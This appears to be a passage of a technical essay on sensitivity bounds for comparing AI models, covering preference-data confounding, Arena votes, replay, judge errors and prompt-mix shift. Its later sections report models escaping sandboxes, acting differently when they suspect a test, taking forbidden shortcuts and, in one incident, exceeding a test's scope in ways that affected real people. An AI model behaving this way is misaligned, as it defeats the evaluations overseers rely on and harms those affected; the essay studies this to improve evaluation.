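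Rare combinations can make reward models less accurate even when there is no confounder. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. They tested the reward models on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% at zero correlation to 59.7% at 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. On pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Unlimited data would solve this problem because every combination does occur, but it would not remove a hidden confounder.

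Confounded preference data don't by themselves confound a later comparison of the models before and after RLHF, because whatever the reward model wrongly learned is part of the treatment. If RLHF made the new model use too much jargon, a randomised test will show how users react to the jargon. But if the developer measures the improvement with the same reward model, or with held-out choices from the same users, the measurements will be wrong in the same direction as the training. A bound on hidden selection doesn't cover this measurement error.

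### Annotators under strain

An annotator's preferences may also change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who work under sustained stress, or who read distressing material all day, come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, and postpone practical advice. If many annotators share these conditions, these shifts in preference would not cancel out.

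In an example with assumed numbers, strained annotators produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this shift. Shared working conditions would also reduce the effective sample size, as repeated users do in a log. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size would be about 48.

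Training can magnify even a 3-point shift. A reward model that fits a preference of 53% instead of 50% gives the favoured answer an extra reward of about 0.12. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, this multiplies the odds of producing that answer by e^(0.12/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β were 0.1, the odds would be 3.3 times as high.

Annotator strain, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a "rater state confound", is usually an effect modifier by the definitions used for annotators above, because a strained annotator who compares both answers to a prompt is strained for both. Strain becomes a confounder if annotators graded the old model in a calm month and the new one in a stressful month. It also becomes one when training a reward model if annotators are most strained while they work through batches of distressing prompts, because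 strain then varies with the type of prompt.

So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF annotators' labels are correlated. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only companies with records of individual annotators could check this. The other four are about how finished models behave, for example whether unusually validating language appears mainly in response to prompts about grief, abuse or loneliness.

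The proposed pilot study would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, and collect five answers to each. It would check whether software can measure the predicted style reliably and whether the style varies with the type of prompt. The paper reports no pilot results, and even a clear positive result would not show that strain was the cause. Showing that would require annotator-level records or an experiment that compares the same kind of work under neutral and stressful conditions.

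### Blind votes on a public site

Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, is the best-known public site for comparing AI models by vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the current procedure. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one. The site then reveals their names and draws new models for the next prompt. Visitors can also pick two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. This rule keeps the most obvious form of hidden selection out of the leaderboard.

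Arena draws the models for each battle at random, but their chances are not all equal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available and at least 20% of battles to involve only public models. Public models typically have equal chances, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave more frequent sampling of new and leading models as an example. Unequal chances can distort a ranking if they change over time as the prompts do, because a model drawn more often in its first month gets a larger share of its votes on that month's prompts. Arena has a record of the chances it set and reweights the votes to correct for them, so Λ is 1.

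Nobody randomises who votes on Arena, which describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Voters also write their own prompts, so their aims influence both their prompts and their votes, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. This confounds any attempt to learn from the votes which style suits which type of prompt. It doesn't confound the comparison between models, because the draw of models doesn't depend on the voter's aims. Those aims do affect whose preferences the ranking averages. Whether those preferences match those of, say, a hospital's staff is a separate question, as is the choice of prompts.

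Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since May it has counted the votes from these battles. Their prompts are longer and harder on average and involve more coding. A model's score may differ between April and June because it averages over different requests.

Arena also found that voters in the new data favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Because users chose that earlier model, the second bias helps a company with many existing users in more battles, even though the models in each battle are drawn at random. The site records position and company, so it could add a term for each to its statistical model and remove their estimated effects. Battles in which the voter skips the vote don't count, so the results describe only cases in which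 somebody had a preference.

Selection can also affect which models' scores are published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a few companies had tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best results. One company tested 27 before releasing a model that took second place. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high through luck alone. This bias doesn't depend on which requests each model received, so no value of Λ describes it. Arena still allows companies to test several variants, but it now marks a pre-release score as preliminary until there are enough new votes, which luck in the old votes can't inflate.

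### When units drop out after a random draw

Arena also runs Agent Mode, where an AI agent does longer tasks such as building a website. Arena recorded 160,480 of these tasks in a typical week. One randomly chosen model handles each session, and the site doesn't reveal which. Arena compares sessions by signals such as whether the user confirmed that the task was complete. It then estimates each model's effect relative to the average model, using the same potential-outcome reasoning as a clinical trial.

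Random routing guarantees that the sessions are comparable when they start, but that guarantee can be lost if an analyst later discards some of them or moves them from one model to another. Arena notes that the system may switch a session to a different model if a response is likely to fail. Suppose models A and B each start 1,000 sessions and would each complete 800, but the system switches 100 of B's failing sessions to A, which completes 50 of them. If the analyst credits each session to the model that finished it, B's completion rate is 800 out of 900, or 89%, and A's is 850 out of 1,100, or 77%. The models are equally good but appear to be 12 points apart because the system moved failing sessions from B to A. Crediting each session to the model that started it keeps the groups comparable, although B's rate of 85% then includes the 50 sessions that A completed.

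Discarding sessions had affected two of Arena's own signals. Until September 2026, its steerability score measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made few mistakes got no credit for the sessions it handled correctly from the start. Suppose half of all sessions are easy. A weak model needs correction in every session, then fixes 90% of its mistakes in easy sessions and 40% in hard ones, for a score of 65%. A strong model needs correction only in hard sessions and fixes 50% of those mistakes, so it scores 50%. The strong model is better at both kinds of session but looks worse, because its score comes only from hard sessions while the weak model's comes from both kinds. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. In October it also changed its measure of failed commands, because the old version had covered only sessions in which something went wrong.

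### Replaying stored prompts

Replay removes selection because both models answer every prompt. No potential outcome is missing, so the analysis doesn't need Λ. If the new model does better on 600 of 1,000 replayed prompts, hidden selection can't have produced that result. We can also see the effect on each prompt and calculate the distribution of individual effects directly, which even a randomised experiment doesn't allow.

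Replay works best for single answers. Jin and Syrgkanis, who combine replay with a small randomised experiment, note that a company can store the prompt, the retrieved documents and the results of any tools, so the remaining variation comes from the model. In a longer conversation, each message from the user depends on the previous answer. If a user wrote "shorter, please" after a long reply from the old model, a replay would send the new model the same request even if its own reply had already been short.

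Scoring the stored answers can reintroduce selection. A company might save money by reusing last year's scores for the old model and paying a new pool of annotators to score only the new model's answers. Both models answered the same prompts, but different annotators scored them, so the whole improvement could be due to the new annotators being more lenient.

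## Can the same bounds cover the choice of prompts?

Replay ensures that both models answer the same prompts, but those prompts may not resemble the ones people send in practice. The comparison is then fair for the replayed prompts but may be wrong for real use. In this case, the type of prompt is an effect modifier, not a confounder. It would be a confounder if users sent easy prompts to the new model and hard ones to the old. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, draw the same distinction for randomised clinical trials, whose participants may respond differently from other patients.

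Test prompts often differ from real ones. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) reports that public benchmarks concentrate on code, mathematics and factual recall, and neglect everyday tasks such as adjusting the tone of a text. Benchmarks about climate change favour science and fact lookup, but *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that real users want broader, more practical knowledge. Using real prompts doesn't fully solve this. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, come from real use, but its developers filtered them and sorted them into chosen subject areas, which changes how common each kind of prompt is.

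### A limit on the mismatch

A prompt's weight is how common prompts like it are in real use, divided by how common they are in the test. We assume that every weight lies between 1/G and G, and the weights must again average 1. These are the same constraints as under Λ, so the worst case has the same two-level solution. The fraction 1/(1 + G) of prompts with the worst results get the weight G, and the rest get 1/G.

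The math is the same, but the terms have different meanings. Λ limits how far hidden factors shift the odds that a request goes to one model rather than the other, while G limits how far the test's mix of prompts departs from real use. The result for each prompt is now the paired difference Y1 − Y0, which we can observe through replay.

Suppose the new model is better by one point on 70% of the test prompts and worse by one point on the other 30%, for a mean gain of 0.4. If G is 1.5, the prompts where it is worse could make up as much as 45% of real use, and the gain could be as low as 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. For G up to about 2.3, the lowest possible gain is 1 − 0.6G, which reaches zero at G = 1.67, when the two groups of prompts are equally common in real use. At G = 2, the gain could be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.7.

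With one-point wins and losses, the breakdown value is 0.5 divided by the share of losses, so we can allow for sampling error by using an upper confidence limit for that share. With 95% confidence, the breakdown value is at least 1.42 with 200 prompts and at least 1.54 with 1,000. More prompts from the same source can raise this lower limit to at most 1.67.

Larger samples can also make an analysis that ignores the mismatch more misleading. In simulations by Asiaee and colleagues, ordinary 95% confidence intervals covered the true effect in the target population about half the time with 200 trial participants, but less than 10% of the time with 5,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Setting a limit on the strength of a hidden effect modifier doesn't help if the limit is too low. In *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026), which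 sets this limit in a different way, the range never covered the true effect in simulations where the assumed strength was below the real one.

Real use also changes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Its similarity score, on which values near 0 mean little overlap, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and only 0.05 between prompts from different regions. We can't read G from such scores, because differences between prompts matter only if they favour one model. If the new model's lead were the same in Tokyo as in Paris, a test with too many Paris prompts would still give the right answer.

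Random variation in the models' answers can make the bounds too wide. Suppose the new model has a 70% chance of winning on every prompt. Its expected gain is 0.4 whatever the mix of prompts. But a single run would show wins on about 70% of prompts and losses on 30%, and the calculation would again give a breakdown value of 1.67, because the worst case gives extra weight to prompts on which the new model lost by chance. Running each prompt several times and averaging the differences reduces this problem.

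### The median and the 10th percentile

The same approach gives bounds on quantiles of the paired difference. Suppose graders score both models' answers to each test prompt and get the differences below. The last two rows show the limits at G = 2.

| New model's score minus old model's | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test prompts | 3% | 5% | 13% | 19% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
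| Test share at or below | 3% | 8% | 21% | 40% | 65% | 85% | 100% |
| Lowest possible share in real use | 1.5% | 4% | 10.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 70% | 100% |
| Highest possible share in real use | 6% | 16% | 42% | 70% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 100% |

These limits come from the earlier formulas for a distribution function, with a = 1/G and b = G. They are wider than the limits for a usage log with Λ = 2, because a log contains the new model's results for a share p of the target requests, whereas here we have no results from real use.

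In the test, the median difference is +1 and the 10th percentile is −1. If G is 2, the median in real use lies between the test's 25% and 75% quantiles, which are 0 and +2, and the 10th percentile lies between the test's 5% and 20% quantiles, which are −2 and −1. The typical prompt would then get an answer at least as good as before, but the new model could be worse by two points or more on up to 16% of prompts.

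The mean difference, 0.78 in the test, could fall to zero at G = 1.85. The median could reach zero at G = 1.25, but it can't become negative until G is 2.38. The median is therefore less robust than the mean if a tie counts as a failure to improve, and more robust if it doesn't.

These are quantiles of the effects on individual prompts, which we can't learn from a usage log even without confounding. We could also bound the quantile treatment effect by bounding each model's quantile separately and subtracting, but the resulting range may be too wide because the two models' extreme quantiles may require different weights for the same prompt, even though each prompt has only one weight in real use.

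For example, suppose the old model scores 4 on half of the prompts and 8 on the rest, and the new model always scores one point more. The mean gain is 1 for any mix of prompts. But at G = 2 the old model's mean could be as high as 7 and the new model's as low as 6, so separate bounds would allow a loss of one point. Asiaee and colleagues bound the two treatments separately. Their bounds are sharp for a clinical trial, in which each participant receives only one treatment, and for an assumption that limits the change in each treatment's outcomes separately.

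### The density-ratio framework

Both Λ and G are special cases of a framework that Jacob Dorn and Luther Yap set out in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*. It compares the distribution we observe with a target distribution, from which an ordinary estimate would give the right answer. The density ratio is how common an outcome is in the target divided by how common it is in the data. An analyst assumes a lower limit L and an upper limit U for this ratio, which must average 1. The share of outcomes that get the higher weight in the worst case is then

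(1 − L)/(U − L)

and the worst-case mean is L times the observed mean plus 1 − L times the mean of that worst share. With L = 1/G and U = G, the share is 1/(1 + G), as before. In the example with one-point wins and losses, at G = 1.67 the worst 37.5% of prompts have a mean difference of −0.6, so the worst case is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. To bound quantiles, we apply the same formula to the share of differences at or below each value.

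The ratio has no units, so G means the same thing whether we record scores in points or on a logarithmic scale. The framework also covers problems that have little to do with prompts or treatment choice. Dorn and Yap apply it to Bavarian towns, which get larger councils once their population passes a threshold. Some towns appear to have manipulated their population figures. The estimated effect of a larger council on spending could be zero if hidden factors changed the odds of manipulation by a factor of 2.71.

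The two limits don't have to be symmetric. If we think some test prompts may never occur in real use, we can set L to zero. With U = 3, the worst case is then the average over the worst third of the prompts. Jeong and Namkoong (2020) use this version in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* to ask how small a part of the study population can be before a finding might fail. In the example with one-point wins and losses, the new model keeps its lead in any subset containing more than 60% of the test prompts.

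A much smaller change can reverse a close ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen to affect the ranking most, could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more robust.

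No published study appears to have applied these bounds to paired scores from replayed prompts. The closest work is probably that of Asiaee and colleagues, who keep the ratio between outcomes in a target population and outcomes in a trial between 1/Λ and Λ, and derive the same two-level worst case. Using the paired difference as the outcome, with one weight per prompt, is an adaptation of their method.

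### How prompt categories narrow the bounds

If the company knows how common each category of prompt is in real use, it can weight the categories to match and use G only for differences within categories. Suppose half the test prompts in the example are about coding and half about writing. The new model wins on 90% of the coding prompts and 50% of the writing prompts, which gives the same 70% overall.

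If real use has the same even split, the breakdown value rises from 1.67 to 2.24. As in a usage log, the weights must reproduce the known split, so the worst case can't give extra weight to writing prompts, which account for most of the losses.

Suppose instead that writing makes up 75% of real use. The corrected gain is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, half the original estimate, and the breakdown value falls to 1.32. Recording categories has made the finding more accurate but less robust, though the range is still narrower for a given amount of mismatch. Without categories, G would have to be at least 2 to allow for the shortage of writing prompts, which gives the range from −0.2 to +0.7. With categories, if a G of 1.25 is enough to cover the remaining differences, the gain lies between 0.04 and 0.36.

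Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, give the same reason for treating recorded and unrecorded differences separately. Their model lets recorded characteristics have any amount of influence on who enters a sample, and limits only the part of the selection that those characteristics don't explain. One of their applications is an online health survey with many non-respondents, which they compare with a telephone survey that had a better response rate.

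In *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021) tested a related method on Californian welfare-to-work programmes. They used a trial in Los Angeles to predict the effect in Riverside, and vice versa, then checked each prediction against the actual trial. Requiring the weights to reproduce the recorded characteristics of the target population made the bounds noticeably narrower. The bounds still covered the actual result once the limit on hidden differences was large enough.

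### Missing prompts and hand-picked tests

A kind of prompt that the test lacks gets no weight at any G, because G times zero is zero. This may do little harm if results on the missing prompts resemble results in the test. Suppose 10% of real prompts are of a missing kind, the new model loses by one point on all of them, and the other 90% match the test. Losses then make up 37% of real use instead of 30%, and a G of about 1.23 covers the difference. But if the new model loses by ten points on the missing prompts, no finite G is large enough, because the test contains no result like that.

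For example, *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) lists refusing inappropriate requests among the concepts that Chatbot Arena's data cover worst. A comparison on those data could easily miss a large decline in how well a model refuses such requests.

If the company can estimate how much of real use is missing from the test, it can assume the worst possible score for that part. In the example with one-point wins and losses, the gain at G = 1.25 is at least 0.25 on the kinds of prompts in the test. If the new model could lose by at most one point on each missing prompt, the overall gain remains positive as long as less than 20% of real use is missing. The 10th percentile is more fragile, because once a tenth of real use is missing, it could be the worst score on the scale regardless of the test results.

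A developer may also choose a test because the new model does well on it. Suppose the new model and the old one each win on half of all real prompts, and the developer quietly drops 57% of the prompts on which the new model loses. The new model then wins on 70% of the remaining prompts. The statistical model of Sahoo and colleagues allows selection to depend on the outcome itself, within the limit set by G, and a G of 1.67 is just large enough to cover this case. If the developer drops every prompt on which the new model loses, no finite G is large enough.

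Reporting only the best of several benchmarks exaggerates a gain, just as publishing only the best of many model variants does, and G doesn't cover this either. If the two models are equally good and the developer tries 20 benchmarks of 100 representative prompts each, the best result will show a mean gain of about 0.19, even though the correct G is 1.

Other mismatches come from the setting in which a model is used. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) separates differences in the make-up of a population, which reweighting can correct, from differences between places or conditions, which it can't. Suppose a company has tested its models in short conversations without a search tool, where the new model leads by 1 point, and in long conversations with one, where it leads by 2.2. The product will use the search tool in short conversations.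 If the effects of the tool and of conversation length add up, they account for the extra 1.2 points, but the tests don't show how much is due to each. If neither can change the lead by more than 1 point, the lead in the product is between 1.2 and 2 points. Testing more prompts in the first two settings won't narrow that range, but a test with the search tool in short conversations would measure the lead directly.

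## Which errors do the bounds not cover?

Λ limits how strongly hidden factors can influence which model answers a request, and G limits how far test prompts can depart from real ones. A reported improvement can also be wrong for reasons that neither limit covers. Sometimes the bounds are meaningless because there is nothing for Λ to limit. More often they are misleading because the calculation is correct but is about something other than what the reader wants to know.

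| Problem | What happens to the bounds | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answer every prompt | Meaningless, since nobody chose between the models | Using the paired differences directly |
| The judge makes mistakes | Misleading, since they cover the judge's scores and not quality | Human labels, or the same content at two lengths |
| The model changes something else, such as answer length or suspicion of a test | Misleading if the analyst treats this as a confounder | Varying the length or the test cue directly |
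| Several parts of training changed at once | Meaningless as evidence about which change helped | Repeated training runs that change one thing |
| The model changes but its name doesn't | Misleading | Recording the exact version behind each answer |
| Some requests never go to one of the models | Undefined for those requests, or misleading if nobody knows which they are | Excluding them or assuming the worst |
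| One user's model affects another user's results | Misleading | Assigning whole teams or time periods |

### Two answers to every prompt

Replay runs each prompt under both conditions, so nobody chooses which condition a prompt gets, and a breakdown value calculated from replayed prompts would describe a selection process that didn't happen. Replay instead gives the paired differences Y1 − Y0, which medical researchers normally can't observe because each patient gets only one treatment at a time.

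These differences are partly due to chance, because a language model's output is usually somewhat random. Suppose the old model has an 80% chance of passing on every prompt and the new one has a 90% chance. In a single replay, the new model passes where the old one fails on 18% of prompts (0.9 × 0.2), and fails where the old one passes on 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The upgrade does not harm that 8% of prompts, because it raises the chance of passing on all of them.

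A second replay can show whether the new model's losses reflect real harm or chance. If the model really is worse on some prompts, it will tend to lose on them again, whereas if it lost by chance, it will lose again on only about 8% of the same prompts. If the runs are independent, the covariance between the differences in the two replays equals the variance of the true effects across prompts, which is zero here. Averaging ten runs per model would also reduce the standard deviation of the differences from 0.5 to 0.16.

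The bounds are still needed when replay is possible, because some outcomes occur only after somebody uses the answer. A company can ask two models for the same software patch and test both patches. But only one patch goes into the product, so nobody finds out how much maintenance the other would have needed. One potential outcome is then missing again, and if users chose the model, Λ has its usual meaning.

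### Judges that make mistakes

Random assignment gives both models similar requests, but it doesn't make the judge accurate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If a share θ of a model's answers is correct, the judge will on average accept a share of

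sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a model that is right half the time gets a score of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. If the judge is equally accurate for both models, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (0.6 here), so the judge understates real improvements but can't create false ones.

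A judge that is less accurate for one model can create an apparent difference between two equally good models. Suppose both models are right half the time, but the new one writes longer answers, which makes its mistakes harder for the judge to catch. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model, but it also accepts 30% of the old model's wrong answers and 50% of the new one's. Overall, it accepts 60% of the old model's answers and 70% of the new one's. If the company assigned the models at random, Λ is 1 and the bounds shrink to a single estimate of a 10-point gain, even though the models are equally accurate.

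Lee and colleagues propose having people label a sample of the answers, estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from those labels, and solving the formula for θ. In the example, this gives the correct 50% for both models if the company estimates the error rates separately for each model. If it estimates them only on the old model's answers and applies them to both, the new model's corrected score is 67%, and the false gain grows from 10 points to 17.

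With few human labels, the estimated error rates may be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) keeps each rate within a plausible range calculated from the labels. This adds a small bias but reduces random error, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods.

An analyst who has only limits on the judge's error rates can calculate bounds instead. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study how common some property is, such as toxicity, when only language models have labelled the texts. They prove that with no information about accuracy, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however many models do the labelling and however often they agree. The models may share the same training data and make the same mistakes. But if a judge catches at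 least a share a of the true cases and clears at least a share b of the rest, and it flags a share m in total, the true share lies between

(m + b − 1)/b  and  m/a

with both limits kept between 0% and 100%. In their example, experts considered 65% of 1,000 responses toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%, caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and cleared 87.1% of the others, which gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7%. If the analyst had kept only the number of toxic votes from three models, without recording which model cast them, the range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%.

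Chen and colleagues bound one share at a time, but we can adapt the method to compare two models. Suppose a judge in a randomised test flags 33% of the old model's answers as failures and 18% of the new one's. If it catches at least 90% of real failures and clears at least 90% of acceptable answers, the old model's true failure rate is between 25.6% and 36.7%, and the new one's is between 8.9% and 20%. The improvement is therefore between 5.6 and 27.8 points. These ranges allow the judge's error rates to differ between the two models. If we lower both 90% minimums together, the lower end of the improvement reaches zero at 85%. The judge's errors therefore can't account for the whole improvement as long as both error rates stay below 15% on each model, which matches the 15-point gap between the shares it flagged. The 85% threshold is like a breakdown value, but the company can use a few hundred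 human labels to check whether the judge meets it.

#### Can we remove the bias without human labels?

Developers often ask a judge which of two answers is better and then correct statistically for its taste for long answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the comparisons alone can't support this correction. In the usual model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are

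(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

plus a term for which answer appears first. Suppose long answers always win. They may be better, in which case c is zero, or they may be no better and c may be large. If we add some multiple of length to every answer's quality and subtract the same multiple from c, the predictions for every possible comparison stay the same.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. The data contained no information about c, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position is easier to handle because the same pair can appear in both orders.

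A correction therefore depends on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length, and works well when that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues padded answers with authoritative-sounding but empty clauses, and on these the correction helped five inexpensive judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. But in a collection of news summaries where longer ones tended to be better, it reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. Stronger judges showed little of this bias, although Xu and colleagues tested some of them on only one or two sets of answers.

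There are two ways to supply the missing information. One is to collect some trusted labels and use the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, though the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. With ten labels, it accepted a helpful correction only 34% of the time. The other way is to present the same content at two lengths, so that quality is the same and any preference for the longer version measures c. A company comparing two AI models could produce a short and a long version of each answer, provided that the rewriting doesn't add or remove mistakes.

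Using several judges still requires an assumption about what makes their scores agree. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden factors that make many judges' scores rise and fall together. It treats the strongest factor as quality and the others as shared biases, then combines the scores using only the quality factor. On 12 benchmarks, this reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. On one dataset of human preferences, however, one version of the method was right 54.3% of the time and the majority vote 62.6%. If all the judges respond more strongly to length than to accuracy, the method will mistake length for quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest checking for this with a small set of human ratings. Λ doesn't limit these shared biases, which *CARE* calls "confounders", because they affect how judges score the answers, not which model produced them.

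None of this is a problem if the judge's opinion is the outcome of interest. A company that wants to know whether users' ratings rose can use the ratings as they are. It needs a correction only if it claims that the answers became more accurate or less harmful.

### Consequences of the model

A user's request for a detailed answer comes before the choice of model and can influence it, so it may be a confounder. The length of the answer comes after that choice and is partly a result of it. If a new model gives better answers because it uses the extra length to check its work, an analyst who compares only answers of equal length will underestimate the improvement.

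Suspicion of being tested is another consequence of the model. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of restricted environments in controlled tests. But Anthropic also found that it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

This suspicion can't be a confounder, because it didn't influence which model Anthropic tested. The decline in the tests is a real effect of changing the model, but the effect may depend on that suspicion and disappear in real use.

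Suppose two models both misbehave in 2% of sessions when they suspect a test and in 20% when they don't. The old model suspects a test in 20% of test sessions and the new one in 60%, so the old model misbehaves in 16.4% of test sessions and the new one in 9.2%. This improvement has a breakdown value of 1.78, but that value is irrelevant to real use, where both models misbehave 20% of the time if neither suspects a test.

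Comparing only sessions in which the model doesn't suspect a test works in this example, because suspicion was equally likely in every scenario, but it can fail if some scenarios look more like tests than others. For example, if half the scenarios are blatant traps and half are subtle, both models might misbehave in 30% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones when they don't suspect a test. If the old model never suspects a test, it misbehaves in 20% of its unsuspecting sessions. If the new model recognises every blatant trap, its unsuspecting sessions are all subtle ones, and it misbehaves in 10% of them. The new model appears to have improved by 10 percentage points, but only because the analyst has compared different scenarios. Comparing the models within each kind of scenario would give a fair comparison for the subtle half, but the blatant half would have no unsuspecting sessions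 from the new model.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also hard to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 notes that models don't always voice this suspicion. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked for it in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. Awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures hardly show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

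Changing the cue directly gives better evidence. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. (Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards.)

| Share of runs with a shortcut | Without the line | With the line |
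|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The upgrade reduced shortcuts by 23 points without the line and by 46 points with it, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on how obvious the test is. This result is tentative because it comes from one environment and a few days' work. Adding the line also tests only the effect of raising suspicion. The model may have been suspicious even without the line, so the improvement in real use could be smaller than 23 points.

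The sensitivity bounds of Frauen and colleagues cover effects that pass through an intermediate variable, so an analyst could use them to estimate limits on how much of an improvement would remain if suspicion stayed constant. Λ would then limit the influence of hidden factors that link suspicion with behaviour, such as how blatant a scenario is. But the analyst would still need a reliable measure of suspicion.

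### Did RLHF cause the improvement?

A developer may claim that RLHF improved a model, which goes further than saying the new model is better. For this claim, the treatment is a training method, and the unit is a whole training run. The propensity score would be the probability that a run with given characteristics includes RLHF. A developer with one run of each kind can't estimate this probability, so there is no estimate to apply Λ to. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because they all go to the same two models.

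Successive releases usually differ in their data, computing power and other training as well. Suppose a developer could train all four combinations of old or new data, with or without RLHF, and got these success rates:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Without RLHF | 70% | 75% |
| With RLHF | 72% | 80% |

If the developer released only the first and last of these models, users would see a 10-point gain. RLHF adds 2 points with the old data and 5 with the new data, so even someone who knew all four numbers couldn't say exactly how much of the 10 points is due to RLHF.

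Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Incidents would fall under either explanation, so counting them can't distinguish the two.

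Chance in training adds more uncertainty, because repeating the same training with a different random seed would produce a model that scores somewhat differently. Suppose the scores from such repeats have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one run with RLHF and one without then has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a measured gain of 5 points has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 10.5, even with unlimited prompts. With five runs of each kind, the interval would be about 2.5 to 7.5. This uncertainty matters only for claims about the training method, not for deciding whether to use the new model, whose score already includes the effect of its random seed.

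The best evidence for a claim about RLHF usually comes from comparing the model immediately before and after that stage. Both versions share all earlier training, and replay can measure the difference between them on every prompt. That difference may also come from the stage's extra computation and new prompts, not only from the preferences. To isolate the preferences, a developer could repeat the stage with the same prompts and amount of computation but randomly shuffled rewards.

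Λ could be meaningful again if we had many training runs. For example, a researcher might collect 200 open models, some trained with RLHF and some without, and record their size, data and release date. Hidden factors such as the developers' skill could affect both the choice to use RLHF and the result, and Λ would limit their influence on that choice. But the ranges would probably be wide, because there would be only 200 models, many of them built on the same few base models.

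### Changing versions

All the bounds assume that "the new model" means the same thing throughout the log. Suppose an update in the middle of a month reduces a model's success rate from 90% to 70%. If traffic is steady, the average success rate in that month's log is 80%, and any range around that figure describes a mixture of the two versions that is no longer available.

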